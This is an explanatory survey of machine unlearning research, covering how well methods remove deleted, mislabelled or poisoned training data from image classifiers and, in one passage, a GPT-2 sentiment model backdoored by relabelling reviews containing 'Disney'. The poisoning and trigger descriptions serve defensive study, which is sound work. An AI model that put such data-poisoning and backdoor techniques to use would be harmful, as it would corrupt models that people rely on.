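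EU-1 scored as well as full retraining on a test that deleted a whole class, but on the harder Interclass Confusion test the network still confused the two classes, even on new images. Assigning random wrong labels to random images was a less revealing test, because the network memorised the labels but they had no detectable effect on how it classified new images.

The test also shows that unlearning sometimes requires learning something new. If half the cats are labelled "dog" and half the dogs "cat", the original model can't learn to tell the two apart, but a model retrained without the mislabelled images can, because the remaining labels are all correct. A method that only erases information can't give the model this ability, so Goel and colleagues expected methods that ignore the retain set to do badly.

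Training choices made before any deletion request also affect how well unlearning works. When Goel and colleagues trained the original model with early stopping and CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, the model memorised fewer of the wrong labels. Retraining its last 10 layers then worked almost as well as retraining the last 50 layers of an ordinary model. They caution that a method claiming to handle any deletion must pass the test, but that passing does not prove the method removes everything.

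### Removing poison when every bad example is known

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some training examples to make the trained model misbehave. The methods were fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added noise, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, CF-k, EU-k and SSD. The models were a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images and a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge whether IMDb film reviews were positive. Poisoned examples made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the images.

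None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison, even though each received the complete list of poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the original training compute.

The indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on all images. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs of unlearning, in per cent, with the best learning rate the researchers found:

| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
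|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no unlearning | 81.67 | 69.62 |
| Retrained | 89.24 | 89.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.71 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | 84.15 |
| CF-k | 71.20 | 63.80 |
| EU-k | 49.90 | 43.26 |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | 10 | 10 |

With 750 poisoned images, fine-tuning recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy and SCRUB about half. CF-k and EU-k left the network worse than before, probably because they train only the last layers, which rely on features the poison has already damaged. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the network to random guessing.

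The targeted poison is meant to make the network misclassify one chosen test image and otherwise behave normally. Fine-tuning kept the network accurate but typically didn't remove the poison. Gradient ascent removed some of it from the ResNet-18 but lowered test accuracy by well over 10 points. For GPT-2, the researchers instead planted a trigger by changing the labels of training reviews that contained the word "Disney", and no method removed it. *MUBox* (2025) also found methods that improved a poisoned network's test accuracy without unlearning the poison.

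A developer who watched only test accuracy would therefore conclude that fine-tuning had worked in both cases. The targeted poisoning attack failed in 71.2% of trials before any unlearning, so only the other 28.8% provide evidence on whether a method removes the poison's effect.

### A poison made of noise

Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a poison that does almost no harm but is easy to look for. They add random noise to each chosen training image and keep a record of it:

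x′ = x + ξ, with ξ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where x is the clean image, ξ the noise and σ its standard deviation in each pixel. After unlearning, they compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the clean image. It gives the direction in which changing the image would raise the loss fastest. The score for the image is

s = (g · ξ) / (σ‖g‖)

which measures how far the noise points along that gradient. For an invented image with two pixels, let g = (3, 4), ξ = (0.5, 0.25) and σ = 0.5. Then g · ξ is 2.5, the length of g is 5, and s = 2.5 / (0.5 × 5) = 1.

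A score of 1 for a single image means little, because if the network never trained on the noise, g and ξ are independent and s follows a standard normal distribution. The average over many images is much more informative. With 750 images and no remaining influence, the average should fall within about 0.04 of zero roughly two-thirds of the time.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the average differed from zero by 0.346 before unlearning and by 0.234 after noisy fine-tuning. For noise that the network had never seen, the difference was 0.013. Fine-tuning therefore removed about a third of the effect, and the remainder was still more than six times the expected random variation.

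Testing with Gaussian poison takes only one training run and doesn't need U-LiRA's shadow models, because the evaluator generated the noise and can calculate from probability theory the scores to expect from a network that never saw it. Preparing the Gaussian poison for a ResNet-18 took about half a minute, compared with half an hour for the targeted poison and a week for the indiscriminate one.

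The scores can also serve as a membership inference attack. In the next table, "detected" is the share of poisoned images that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise. Complete unlearning would give 1%. The poison made up 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

| Model | Test accuracy | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | – | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.2% | 2.8% |
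| CF-k | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EU-k | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Retrained | 89.9% | 1.0% (expected) |

Fine-tuning removed nothing measurable. Noisy fine-tuning worked best but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. That result did not hold for GPT-2. When 2.5% of the reviews were poisoned, GPT-2's accuracy fell to 81.4% after noisy fine-tuning, compared with 88.5% after retraining.

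Most of the methods seemed to succeed when tested with a standard loss-based attack, but at a false positive rate of 1%, that attack could hardly identify the forget set even in the original model.

The Gaussian test is good at showing that a forget set as a whole still influences a network. It gives much weaker evidence about any one image, since even before unlearning, the attack finds fewer than 3 in 100 images. The evaluator also has to add the noise before training, so the test can assess a method but can't check a deletion request for ordinary photographs.

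### Why the poison might survive

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that poisoned examples move the weights further than clean examples, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the compute budget allows. To test this, they trained logistic regression on features from a ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned examples shifted the fitted weights much further than removing 384 random clean ones.

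The other explanation is that poison may move the weights at right angles to the gradients of clean data, so fine-tuning on clean data can't move them back. The earlier two-weight age classifier shows how this could happen. Its retained photograph shows no hat, so fine-tuning changes only the weight on grey hair and leaves the weight on the hat at 0.5, no matter how long it runs.

The test of this second idea used linear regression on artificial data with 1,000 features, only 50 of which were informative. It compared 1,000 poisoned examples with 3,200 clean ones, a number chosen so that removing either group would shift the model equally far. The gradients of the clean data were nearly at right angles to the shift needed to remove the poison.

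Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes from convex models. The result on direction also fits poorly with the tests on deep networks, because the linear experiment used indiscriminate poison, the only kind whose damage fine-tuning mostly repaired in the ResNet-18. Fine-tuning may have restored accuracy without reversing the original shift, but the linear experiment can't show that.

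### When the developer finds only some of the bad data

A developer who discovers poisoned data will rarely find all of it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, assuming that the developer inspects a random part of the training set and finds a representative sample of the bad examples. The aim is to correct the network's behaviour on everything the bad data affected, so a retrained model is no longer the natural standard. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about retraining, since the retain set may still contain manipulated data.

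The researchers poisoned the data with a trigger by whitening a few pixels in the bottom right corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, and labelling them all as the same class. The network learned to give that label to any image with the white patch. The researchers then ran each unlearning method with 10% of the poisoned images identified, then 20%, and so on up to all of them.

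Retraining failed to remove the trigger even when the researchers had identified 80% of the poisoned images. The 100 that remained among nearly 50,000 images were enough to teach the network the trigger again. Fine-tuning and SCRUB also train on the retain set and did badly for the same reason. When the researchers swapped the labels of cats and dogs instead, retraining worked steadily better as they identified more of the mislabeled images.

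SSD removed the trigger when only 10% of the poisoned images (50) had been identified. It involves no further training, so the network cannot relearn the trigger. But SSD lowered accuracy on unaffected images by 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100, and it did nothing to correct the swapped labels.

Goel and colleagues looked for the reason in the ratio SSD uses to pick weights, which is a weight's importance for the forget set divided by its importance for the retain set. A few weights had ratios of up to about 800 with the trigger, but none reached 200 with swapped labels. A trigger seems to depend on a few weights that SSD can find, while confusion between two classes seems to be spread across more of them. This may also help explain why SSD failed on Pawelczyk and colleagues' Gaussian poison even when every poisoned example was identified, since the noise in each image is independent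 and the images share no common pattern.

SCRUB also succeeded in a test on medical scans with only two classes. If the wrong label is "tumour", pushing the network away from it leaves only the correct answer. With ten classes, pushing the network away from a wrong label does not show which of the other nine is right.

### Methods that beat retraining

Several later methods do better than retraining when only some of the poisoned data has been identified. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved SSD by making its estimates of importance less sensitive to extreme values and by strengthening the edit until the network stopped giving the identified images their poisoned label. A poisoned image counts as "healed" if the network gives it its true class. Potion healed 93.72% of the poisoned images on average, compared with 83.41% for SSD and 40.68% for retraining. These averages cover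 poison rates from 0.2% to 2% and cases where anywhere from one poisoned image to all of them had been identified. Potion lowered accuracy by 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for SSD.

Potion was designed for triggers and fails on other kinds of bad data. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute this to the regularity of the bad data, meaning how much the examples have in common. A trigger is highly regular, so a network retrained with only a few missed examples relearns it and applies it to every image that carries it. A missed random wrong label harms little beyond its own image, but because such labels have nothing in common, no small group of weights holds them all, and Potion damages the network when it searches for one.

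REM tries to handle both cases by giving the bad data a separate place in the network:

1. Add new neurons to the trained network.
2. Use only the identified bad examples to remove the fault from the original neurons, which also lowers accuracy.
3. Repair the network by training on all the data. Every example passes through the original neurons and a small selection of the new ones. All the identified bad examples share one selection, which becomes a channel for the fault.
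4. Delete the new neurons.

The hope is that bad examples the developer missed will also use the new neurons during the repair, so that their influence disappears with them. Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad images. These results, in per cent, are averages over random wrong labels, swapped classes and a trigger, with between 10% and 100% of the bad images identified:

| Method | Bad images healed | Test accuracy |
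|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.33 | 89.94 |
| SCRUB | 47.09 | 90.71 |
| Potion | 49.39 | 53.06 |
| Retrained | 53.61 | 90.46 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98 | 86.97 |
| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 |

REM healed far more bad images than retraining did, at the same accuracy and with the same settings throughout. Even gradient ascent healed more than retraining on average, because it never trains on the contaminated retain set, but it failed badly on some kinds of fault. REM's result is the strongest evidence here that unlearning can repair a network when retraining can't. The result does not yet cover targeted poison, in which the altered images share no visible trigger.

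Some developers no longer have the training data at all. For them, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, proposed a method called CUTS. The developer must know what kind of fault to look for and create new examples of it, for instance by adding the trigger to other images. Fine-tuning on these makes the fault worse and moves the weights from θ to θ′. CUTS then goes the other way:

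θ − a(θ′ − θ)

where a sets the size of the correction. For a trigger, the developer picks the smallest a at which no more than 1% of the new examples still receive the attacker's label.

Mozafari and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a large pretrained image model. After fine-tuning on clean images, the trigger still worked 100% of the time. They scored each method by multiplying test accuracy by the share of triggered images that escaped the attacker's label. CUTS averaged 90.3, close to the 94.5 of a model trained without the poison, while Potion averaged 54.5. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Potion reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

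CUTS was less successful with wrong labels. It recovered about 69% of the lost accuracy in CLIP but only 35% in networks trained from random weights. On a real collection of mislabelled clothing photographs, it raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, while fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled photographs reached 71.6%. A developer who has some correct labels may do better with plain fine-tuning, although such labels are expensive to collect.

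Another approach is to find the rest of the bad data. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single test image that the network misclassifies because of the poison. It estimates how much each training example contributed to that answer, then blurs or rotates the test image, gives it a random label and estimates again. The contributions of poisoned examples drop sharply under almost all such changes, while clean examples show no clear trend. The examples with consistent drops become the forget set.

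Such a search will also flag some clean images. SSD and SCRUB could remove the poison when the list of flagged images was fairly accurate, but they greatly reduced the model's accuracy when the list contained many clean images. Retraining and fine-tuning tolerated these errors much better and gave the best results overall. Fine-tuning did better here than in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study, perhaps because two of the three attacks relied on a fixed trigger. When retraining gives the best repair, the gain comes from finding the bad data, and the developer still has to do all the computation that approximate unlearning was meant to avoid.

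## Why do methods that raise the loss on forgotten data miss the target?

Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all make a network do worse on the forgotten photographs. To match a retrained model, they should make it worse by exactly as much as retraining would. That amount differs from one photograph to the next, and a developer can't know it without retraining. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem.

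The sharp portrait and the blurred face from the U-LiRA example have different target losses. Models trained without the portrait gave it an average margin of 2, a loss of 0.13. For the blurred face, the average margin was −2, a loss of 2.13. If the original network has a loss near zero on both, unlearning should barely change its loss on the portrait but greatly raise its loss on the blurred face. Even if a developer knew the average of the two targets, 1.13, and stopped training when the average loss reached it, the network might have a loss of 1.13 on each photograph. It would then give the correct age group a probability of 32%, far below the portrait's target of 88% and above the blurred face's target of 12%.

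Georgiev and colleagues tracked this in SCRUB on CIFAR-10. For each of several forgotten images, they fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of retrained models and measured how well the unlearned models' average output matched it as unlearning went on. The outputs reached their targets at different times for different images, and many then moved past them. SCRUB also worked acceptably only within a narrow range of learning rates, with the highest less than ten times the lowest.

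The loss on a forgotten photograph sometimes shouldn't rise. If the retain set contains many similar portraits, a model retrained without the photograph will classify it about as well as before. Deleting a group of unusual photographs can also raise the loss on a retained photograph that resembles them. A method that raises the loss on forgotten data and holds it down on retained data can therefore fail to match the retrained model on both.

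SCRUB's rewinding step and ReGUn provide only a rough average target. Hayes and colleagues set a separate target for each random string, but even this did not prevent overshooting.

### A retrained model does well on random forget sets

When the forget set is a random sample of the training data, theory gives at least its average target. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues proved that for a retrained model,

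P(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−2|F|ε²)

where |F| is the number of forgotten examples and test accuracy means accuracy on the whole population. The proof is short. The retrained model never saw the forget set, so a random forget set is just another sample of new data. Each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the sample's accuracy can stray from the population's.

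With 1,000 forgotten photographs, the chance that accuracy on them differs from accuracy on new faces by 5 percentage points or more is at most 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3%. An age classifier that is right on 85% of new faces should therefore be right on 80% to 90% of the forgotten ones. With only 100 photographs, the bound is greater than 1, so it gives no information.

In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) retrained networks without a random 10% of CIFAR-10. These networks correctly classified 94.7% of the forgotten images and 94.4% of the test images.

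The original network is usually right on almost all of its training images, so lowering its accuracy on the forget set from 100% to 94% brings it closer to a retrained network. The bound shows that any further drop is a mistake, but it concerns only average accuracy, not the target for any one photograph. It therefore doesn't establish the conclusion of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues that ascent can't unlearn random forget sets without degrading the model.

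### When descent-ascent moves the wrong way

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and duration for gradient ascent on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also tried 48 combinations of settings for descent-ascent, which pairs ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. Most runs either changed the network little or broke it, as measured by KLoM. SCRUB's runs stayed close to the original model.

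They blame statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set, and show how it can cause harm in a small logistic-regression model. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, of which 100 are to be forgotten. One input feature is present in 200 of the retained examples and 10 of the forgotten ones.

The calculation assumes that the 210 examples share no features with the rest of the data, so the weight w on this feature can be worked out separately. It also assumes that the feature points towards the correct label with strength 1 in every one of these examples. It uses a loss of e^(−w) on each example, as a simpler substitute for the logistic loss, and a ridge penalty of w²/2 to discourage large weights. Descent-ascent minimises the average retain loss minus the average forget loss, plus the penalty.

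At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

- original model: w = (210/1,000) · e^(−w), so w ≈ 0.176
- retrained model: w = (200/900) · e^(−w), so w ≈ 0.185
- descent-ascent: w = (200/900 − 10/100) · e^(−w), so w ≈ 0.110

Retraining raises the weight because the feature is slightly more common in the retain set (22.2%) than in the full data (21%). The retrained model therefore has a slightly lower loss on the ten forgotten examples than the original model. Descent-ascent lowers the weight and raises that loss. Stopping early doesn't help, because the first step already moves the weight in the wrong direction. The original weight is about nine times closer to the retrained weight than the final descent-ascent weight is.

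Descent-ascent misses the target partly because it averages the forget loss over 100 examples and the retain loss over 900, so each forgotten example counts nine times as much as a retained one. In this case, the method would move in the right direction if the ascent term had less than about 12% of the retain term's weight. But a developer wouldn't know that figure, and plain descent on the retain set would reach the retrained weight exactly.

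In this example, descent-ascent moves the weight away from its retrained value when between 3 and 22 of the forgotten examples have the feature. With one or two, it moves the weight towards that value. With 23 or more, both methods lower the weight, but descent-ascent lowers it much further than retraining does. From 60 onwards, the descent-ascent loss has no minimum and the weight falls without limit.

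The forgotten examples in this model are in effect copies of retained ones. When they are more distinctive, ascent can start well. Georgiev and colleagues ran a linear regression with 100 random examples, 400 features and 5 examples to forget. Descent-ascent at first moved quickly towards the retrained weights, but because it had no target, it passed them and diverged.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also show that fine-tuning on the retain set afterwards may not repair the damage. They built a tiny non-convex classifier with 14 training points, four of them identical, and tried to make it forget two of those four. Retraining keeps the original decision boundary, which classifies 11 of the 12 retained points correctly. In descent-ascent, the two forgotten copies cancel out the two retained ones, as if all four had been removed. Its objective is then lower at a different boundary, which misclassifies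 both retained copies. That boundary is a local minimum of the retraining loss, so fine-tuning can get stuck there.

These examples prove that dependence between the two sets can make descent-ascent harmful, but not that this dependence explains the failures in deep networks. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues partly concede this, saying their proofs don't rule out that more complex models or methods avoid the problem. The ResNet-9 runs don't establish the cause either, since the lack of a target alone could also produce runs that either do too little or break the network.

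### Why some forget sets are harder

How far the original model is from its target depends heavily on which examples are to be forgotten. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by how strongly a ResNet-18 memorised them. The memorisation score of an image is

Pr[correct when trained with it] − Pr[correct when trained without it]

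A blurred face that models get right 98% of the time after training on it, but only 15% of the time otherwise, has a score of 0.83. A sharp portrait that models get right 100% of the time after training on it, and 97% of the time otherwise, has a score of 0.03.

Zhao and colleagues made three forget sets of 3,000 images each: one with the lowest scores, one with scores near 0.5 and one with the highest scores. The original network classified every image in all three sets correctly. Retrained networks were right on 99.7%, 73.6% and 23.4% of them, respectively. To match retraining, an unlearning method must therefore leave accuracy on the first set almost unchanged but lower it by about 77 points on the third.

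Each method's score was the product of three factors, one each for the forget, retain and test sets. Each factor was one minus the gap in accuracy on that set between the method's model and a retrained one. A method that matched retraining on all three sets scored 1.

| Method | Low memorisation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 |
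| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
| Random relabelling | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

Most methods do worse as memorisation rises, but random relabelling and SalUn do best on the most memorised images, which a retrained model also usually gets wrong. On the least memorised images, SalUn cut accuracy to 81% when the target was almost 100%, so leaving the model unchanged would have been better.

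Near-duplicates create the same situation across a whole dataset. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that the original and retrained models behaved almost identically on the forget set, even when it made up 10% of the training data. A method that barely changes the model can therefore seem to succeed there.

Zhao and colleagues identify entanglement as a second source of difficulty. They measure it using the network's features just before the final layer, dividing the spread within the forget and retain sets by the distance between the sets' averages. A high value means that the two sets overlap, so changing the network's behaviour on one is likely to change it on the other. *TOFU* (2024) reports a similar spillover in a language model. Unlearning also lowered scores on other data, and those scores fell faster when the data were closer to the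 forget set.

On CIFAR-10, SCRUB's score fell only from 0.944 to 0.920 between low and high entanglement, while random relabelling's score fell from 0.767 to 0.443. Zhao and colleagues suggest that teaching the network a wrong label for one image also affects retained images with similar features.

The evidence on entanglement is weaker than that on memorisation because entanglement and memorisation varied together. The average memorisation score was 0.08 in the least entangled forget set and 0.39 in the most entangled one, and the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set dropped from 95% to 77%. Memorisation probably caused some of the added difficulty in unlearning the more entangled sets. Zhao and colleagues reply that the two properties are distinct, since every entanglement group contained images with memorisation scores across the whole range. That is true, but the groups' average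 scores still differed.

Fan and colleagues, who also developed SalUn, used optimisation to search for the worst possible forget set. Their procedure repeatedly unlearns the current forget set, then changes the selection to favour examples on which the unlearned network still has a low loss. After about 20 rounds, it settles on the examples that are hardest to make the network get wrong.

When the 10% of CIFAR-10 to be forgotten was chosen as a "worst case", even models retrained without those images classified all of them correctly. The images are so typical that the rest of the data teaches the network to recognise them. They are the worst case only if the goal is to make the network lose an ability, rather than to match retraining. CF-k, which barely changes the network, had an average gap from retraining of 0.08 points on these images, compared with 4.36 on random ones, and SCRUB's gap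 was 0.82, compared with 9.91.

Relabelling again overshot. SalUn's average gap rose from 1.89 to 24.51 points, almost entirely because of the gap on a membership inference attack. The attack classed 96% of the forgotten images as non-members after SalUn, but none after retraining. An evaluator who treated a high rate of "non-member" answers as success would have ranked SalUn near the top. Although their labels sound opposite, Fan and colleagues' worst-case images and Zhao and colleagues' low-memorisation images therefore both support the conclusion that the correct change on typical examples is close to none.

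Zhao and colleagues turned this into a procedure called RUM, which divides the forget set into groups by degree of memorisation and unlearns them one after another, with a suitable method for each. For a mixed set of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they did nothing to the least memorised third, fine-tuned for the middle third and used SalUn for the most memorised. This scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 when they used fine-tuning for the whole set at once. How the images were grouped mattered, since fine-tuning in three random groups scored only 0.712.

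*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) objects that memorisation scores take a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues had found a substitute that takes less, the network's average confidence in the correct label over the course of training. It tracks memorisation well and adds about 17% of the compute needed for retraining on CIFAR-10, but the developer has to record it during the original training. It is harder to choose the method for each group. They chose by comparing results with retrained models, and on CIFAR-100 the best choice was instead NegGrad+ for all three groups.

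### Predicting the targets

Georgiev and colleagues first asked whether unlearning would work if the target outputs were known. They fine-tuned the original network to reproduce an actual retrained model's outputs on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. This procedure, called oracle matching, minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs. It does not use gradient ascent, so it does not keep pushing the output for a photograph after it reaches its target.

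Oracle matching came close to retrained models on forgotten, retained and unseen images, using less than 5% of the compute of retraining. A new network trained on the retain set needed more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. Once an image had reached its target, it generally stayed there, and the method tolerated a much wider range of learning rates than SCRUB. So a network that behaves like a retrained one exists close to the original, and ordinary training can find it quickly when given the right targets. This is good evidence that the lack of such targets is a main cause of the failures, at least on these image datasets.

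Datamodel matching replaces the retrained model's outputs with predictions. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts how a network's output on one photograph depends on which examples were in the training data. In the linear version, each training example i has a coefficient β_i(x), its estimated contribution to the output on photograph x. To estimate the coefficients, Georgiev and colleagues train many networks on random halves of the data and fit a regression to their outputs. The predicted output after retraining is then

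h(x) = f(x) − Σ β_i(x), summed over the forget set

where f(x) is the original network's output.

Suppose the original network gives a forgotten photograph a margin of 5. The photograph's own coefficient is 2, and three similar photographs in the forget set have coefficients of 0.4 each, so the target is 5 − 2 − 1.2 = 1.8. The method calculates a target for every photograph in the fine-tuning sample, including the retained ones, and then runs oracle matching with these targets.

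The contributions of similar photographs matter. When Georgiev and colleagues kept only each photograph's own coefficient, the predictions were just as good for random forget sets but worse for groups of similar images. In the example, using only the photograph's own coefficient would have set the target at 3 and left the network too confident.

Datamodel matching did nearly as well as oracle matching, as measured by KLoM. The largest remaining errors were on a minority of retained images, perhaps because the fine-tuning undid some of the original overfitting. Test accuracy stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% on all nine CIFAR-10 forget sets. With the settings that gave the best forgetting, SCRUB's accuracy fell to about 82% on two of these sets, and gradient ascent's fell to 11% on one.

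Most of the computation goes into training the networks behind the predictions. Each network trains on half the data, so even the smaller version, with 1,000 networks, takes about as much computation as 500 ordinary training runs. If each request then takes 5% of the computation of a retraining, the method uses less computation overall than retraining only after about 530 separate requests. The datamodels would also have to stay accurate across all those requests. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests and expect that the datamodels might need recalibrating after too many updates.

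TRAK, a faster way to estimate the coefficients, uses about a thousandth of the compute. The resulting targets were less accurate, but the method still beat the earlier ones with the same amount of compute for fine-tuning. But Georgiev and colleagues say that even the most efficient estimators need at least about as much compute as training the original model. They also tested only networks with 10 or 17 classes, and the compute needed grows with the number of classes because each output needs its own predictions. The initial computation is most likely to be worthwhile for a developer who gets many requests for a small classifier.

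## Is the data gone from the network, or only from its outputs?

Datamodel matching trains a network to give the outputs that retraining would produce, and most tests compare outputs too. But a network can give those outputs while its earlier layers still hold what it learned from the deleted photographs. In an image classifier, every layer except the last helps turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer, or output layer, combines the features into a score for each class.

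Suppose the developer of the age classifier has to remove all photographs of people over 70. The developer could lower the "over 70" score in the output layer until the network never predicts that class. Accuracy on those photographs would then be zero, as in a retrained model. But the features would be unchanged, and anyone with the weights could attach a new output layer to them. The unchanged features also matter if the developer keeps training the network, because later training builds on them.

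### Fitting a new output layer

A linear probe tests the features directly. The evaluator discards the output layer, freezes the other layers, and fits a new output layer on labelled photographs, including some from the forgotten class, people over 70. If the new layer recognises other photographs from that class, the features still separate it from the rest.

Recovering deleted information from a network shows incomplete removal only where the recovery exceeds what the same test finds in a model retrained without the deleted data. A network trained only on younger people, for example, learns to use wrinkles and grey hair to tell 50-year-olds from 65-year-olds, and the same features distinguish 80-year-olds, whom it never saw.

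In these invented results, the probe has to tell people over 70 from an equal number of younger people, so guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Accuracy on "over 70" with its own output layer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 96% |
| Retrained | 0% | 85% |
| Unlearned, method A | 0% | 94% |
| Unlearned, method B | 0% | 85% |
| Unlearned, method C | 0% | 70% |

Retraining lowers the probe's accuracy by 11 points, while method A lowers it by only 2. Method B matches retraining, although its 85% would look like a failure if compared with chance. Method C removes too much, damaging features that a retrained model would have. The probe's accuracy on retrained models also varies with the random seed. If it ranges from 82% to 88%, a score of 87% does not show that a method left any trace of the data.

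A probe may find only a small difference between an unlearned network and a retrained one. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) used SalUn to delete one class at a time from ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10, the networks no longer assigned any of the deleted class's images to that class, but a probe still recognised 98.0% of them, about as many as in the original model. SalUn therefore removed almost nothing that the probe could detect, but even in retrained models the probe recognised 91.8%, only about six points fewer. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 92.5% for SalUn and 87.4% for retraining.

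The same study tested whether SalUn's choice of weights matters. Updating an equal number of random weights, or all the weights, gave probe results within 0.6 points of SalUn's. The mask for one class overlapped with another class's mask about as much as with a mask computed from the retained data. At least in these networks, SalUn seems to pick weights that matter for any class, rather than those that store information about the class to be forgotten.

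### Recovery from five images

A stricter test uses only a few images. It averages the features of five images from the forgotten class and measures how many of the class's other images the network can recognise from that average. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, introduced it for unlearned image classifiers, and Habbati and colleagues used a close variant. So did Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*. All three studies included retrained models and tested SalUn on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

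| Study | Recovered, retrained | Recovered, SalUn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | 58.7% | 95.3% | 36.6 points |
| Habbati and colleagues | 41.5% | 93.2% | 51.7 points |
| Dehghani and colleagues | 10.5% | 44.4% | 33.9 points |

Recovery from retrained models varies so much between studies that a control from one can't be used to judge results in another. A recovery of 44% would be below the control in the first study but is four times the control in the third. The choice of classes, the training procedure and the details of the test probably all contribute. The network matters too. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Dehghani and colleagues recovered an average of 4.2% of a class from retrained ResNet-18 networks, but 72% to 100% from retrained Swin-T networks. SalUn nevertheless exceeded its own control by more than 30 points in all three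 studies, which is good evidence that it leaves traces of a deleted CIFAR-10 class.

However, matching the retrained control on one test does not show that the data is gone. On CIFAR-100, Habbati and colleagues used five images to recover 25.5% of a class both after SalUn and after retraining, but they also recovered 22.4% from a network that had never been trained. The five-image test could therefore hardly distinguish the three networks, while the linear probe still found a five-point difference between SalUn and retraining.

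When only the earlier layers were allowed to change, the networks still stopped predicting the deleted class, but five-image recovery on CIFAR-100 was 59%. Changing the later layers had lowered that score to the level of a retrained network, but had not made the class harder to separate with a linear probe. A developer who checked only the five-image score could mistake the effect of changing the later layers for removal of the data.

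### Measuring how fast the class returns

Relearning tests train the unlearned network on some of the forgotten data and measure how quickly it regains its old ability. Researchers also use them on language models. If the age classifier needs 20 training steps to recognise people over 70 again and a model retrained without that data needs 200, the unlearned network probably kept some of the forgotten information. If both need 20, the speed comes from features that a network learns even without that data.

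The 2026 studies described here fix the amount of relearning and compare how much accuracy returns, rather than counting steps. Ha and colleagues first tried one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on a few forgotten images. This restored little accuracy on the forgotten class for most methods, and where it did, accuracy on the other classes fell sharply. The five-image test then restored much of the forgotten class's accuracy in several of the same networks, so slow relearning is weak evidence of removal.

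Tests with real images have another weakness. The labelled images can teach the network the class afresh, even if little of it was left. Dehghani and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the output layer with artificial feature vectors instead of images. Anything that returns must then come from the network itself. Their Relearning Score combines two quantities:

RS = 2·R_r·R_f / (R_r + R_f)

where R_f is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and R_r is 1 minus any fall in accuracy on the other classes. Suppose the test lowers accuracy on the other classes by 4 points in both an unlearned and a retrained model, and raises accuracy on the forgotten class from 0 to 95% in the first and from 0 to 33% in the second. The scores are 0.95 and 0.49, so the unlearned model's excess is 0.46. Only the excess is evidence of incomplete removal.

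Dehghani and colleagues tested ten methods on ten classes from each of three datasets. This table gives the average share of the forgotten class's test images that ResNet-18 networks recognised after the test:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 23.1% | 69.3% | 30.6% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
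| SalUn | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| DELETE | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Random relabelling | 71.6% | 81.9% | 49.6% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

DELETE trains the network to repeat the original model's predictions with the forgotten class left out.

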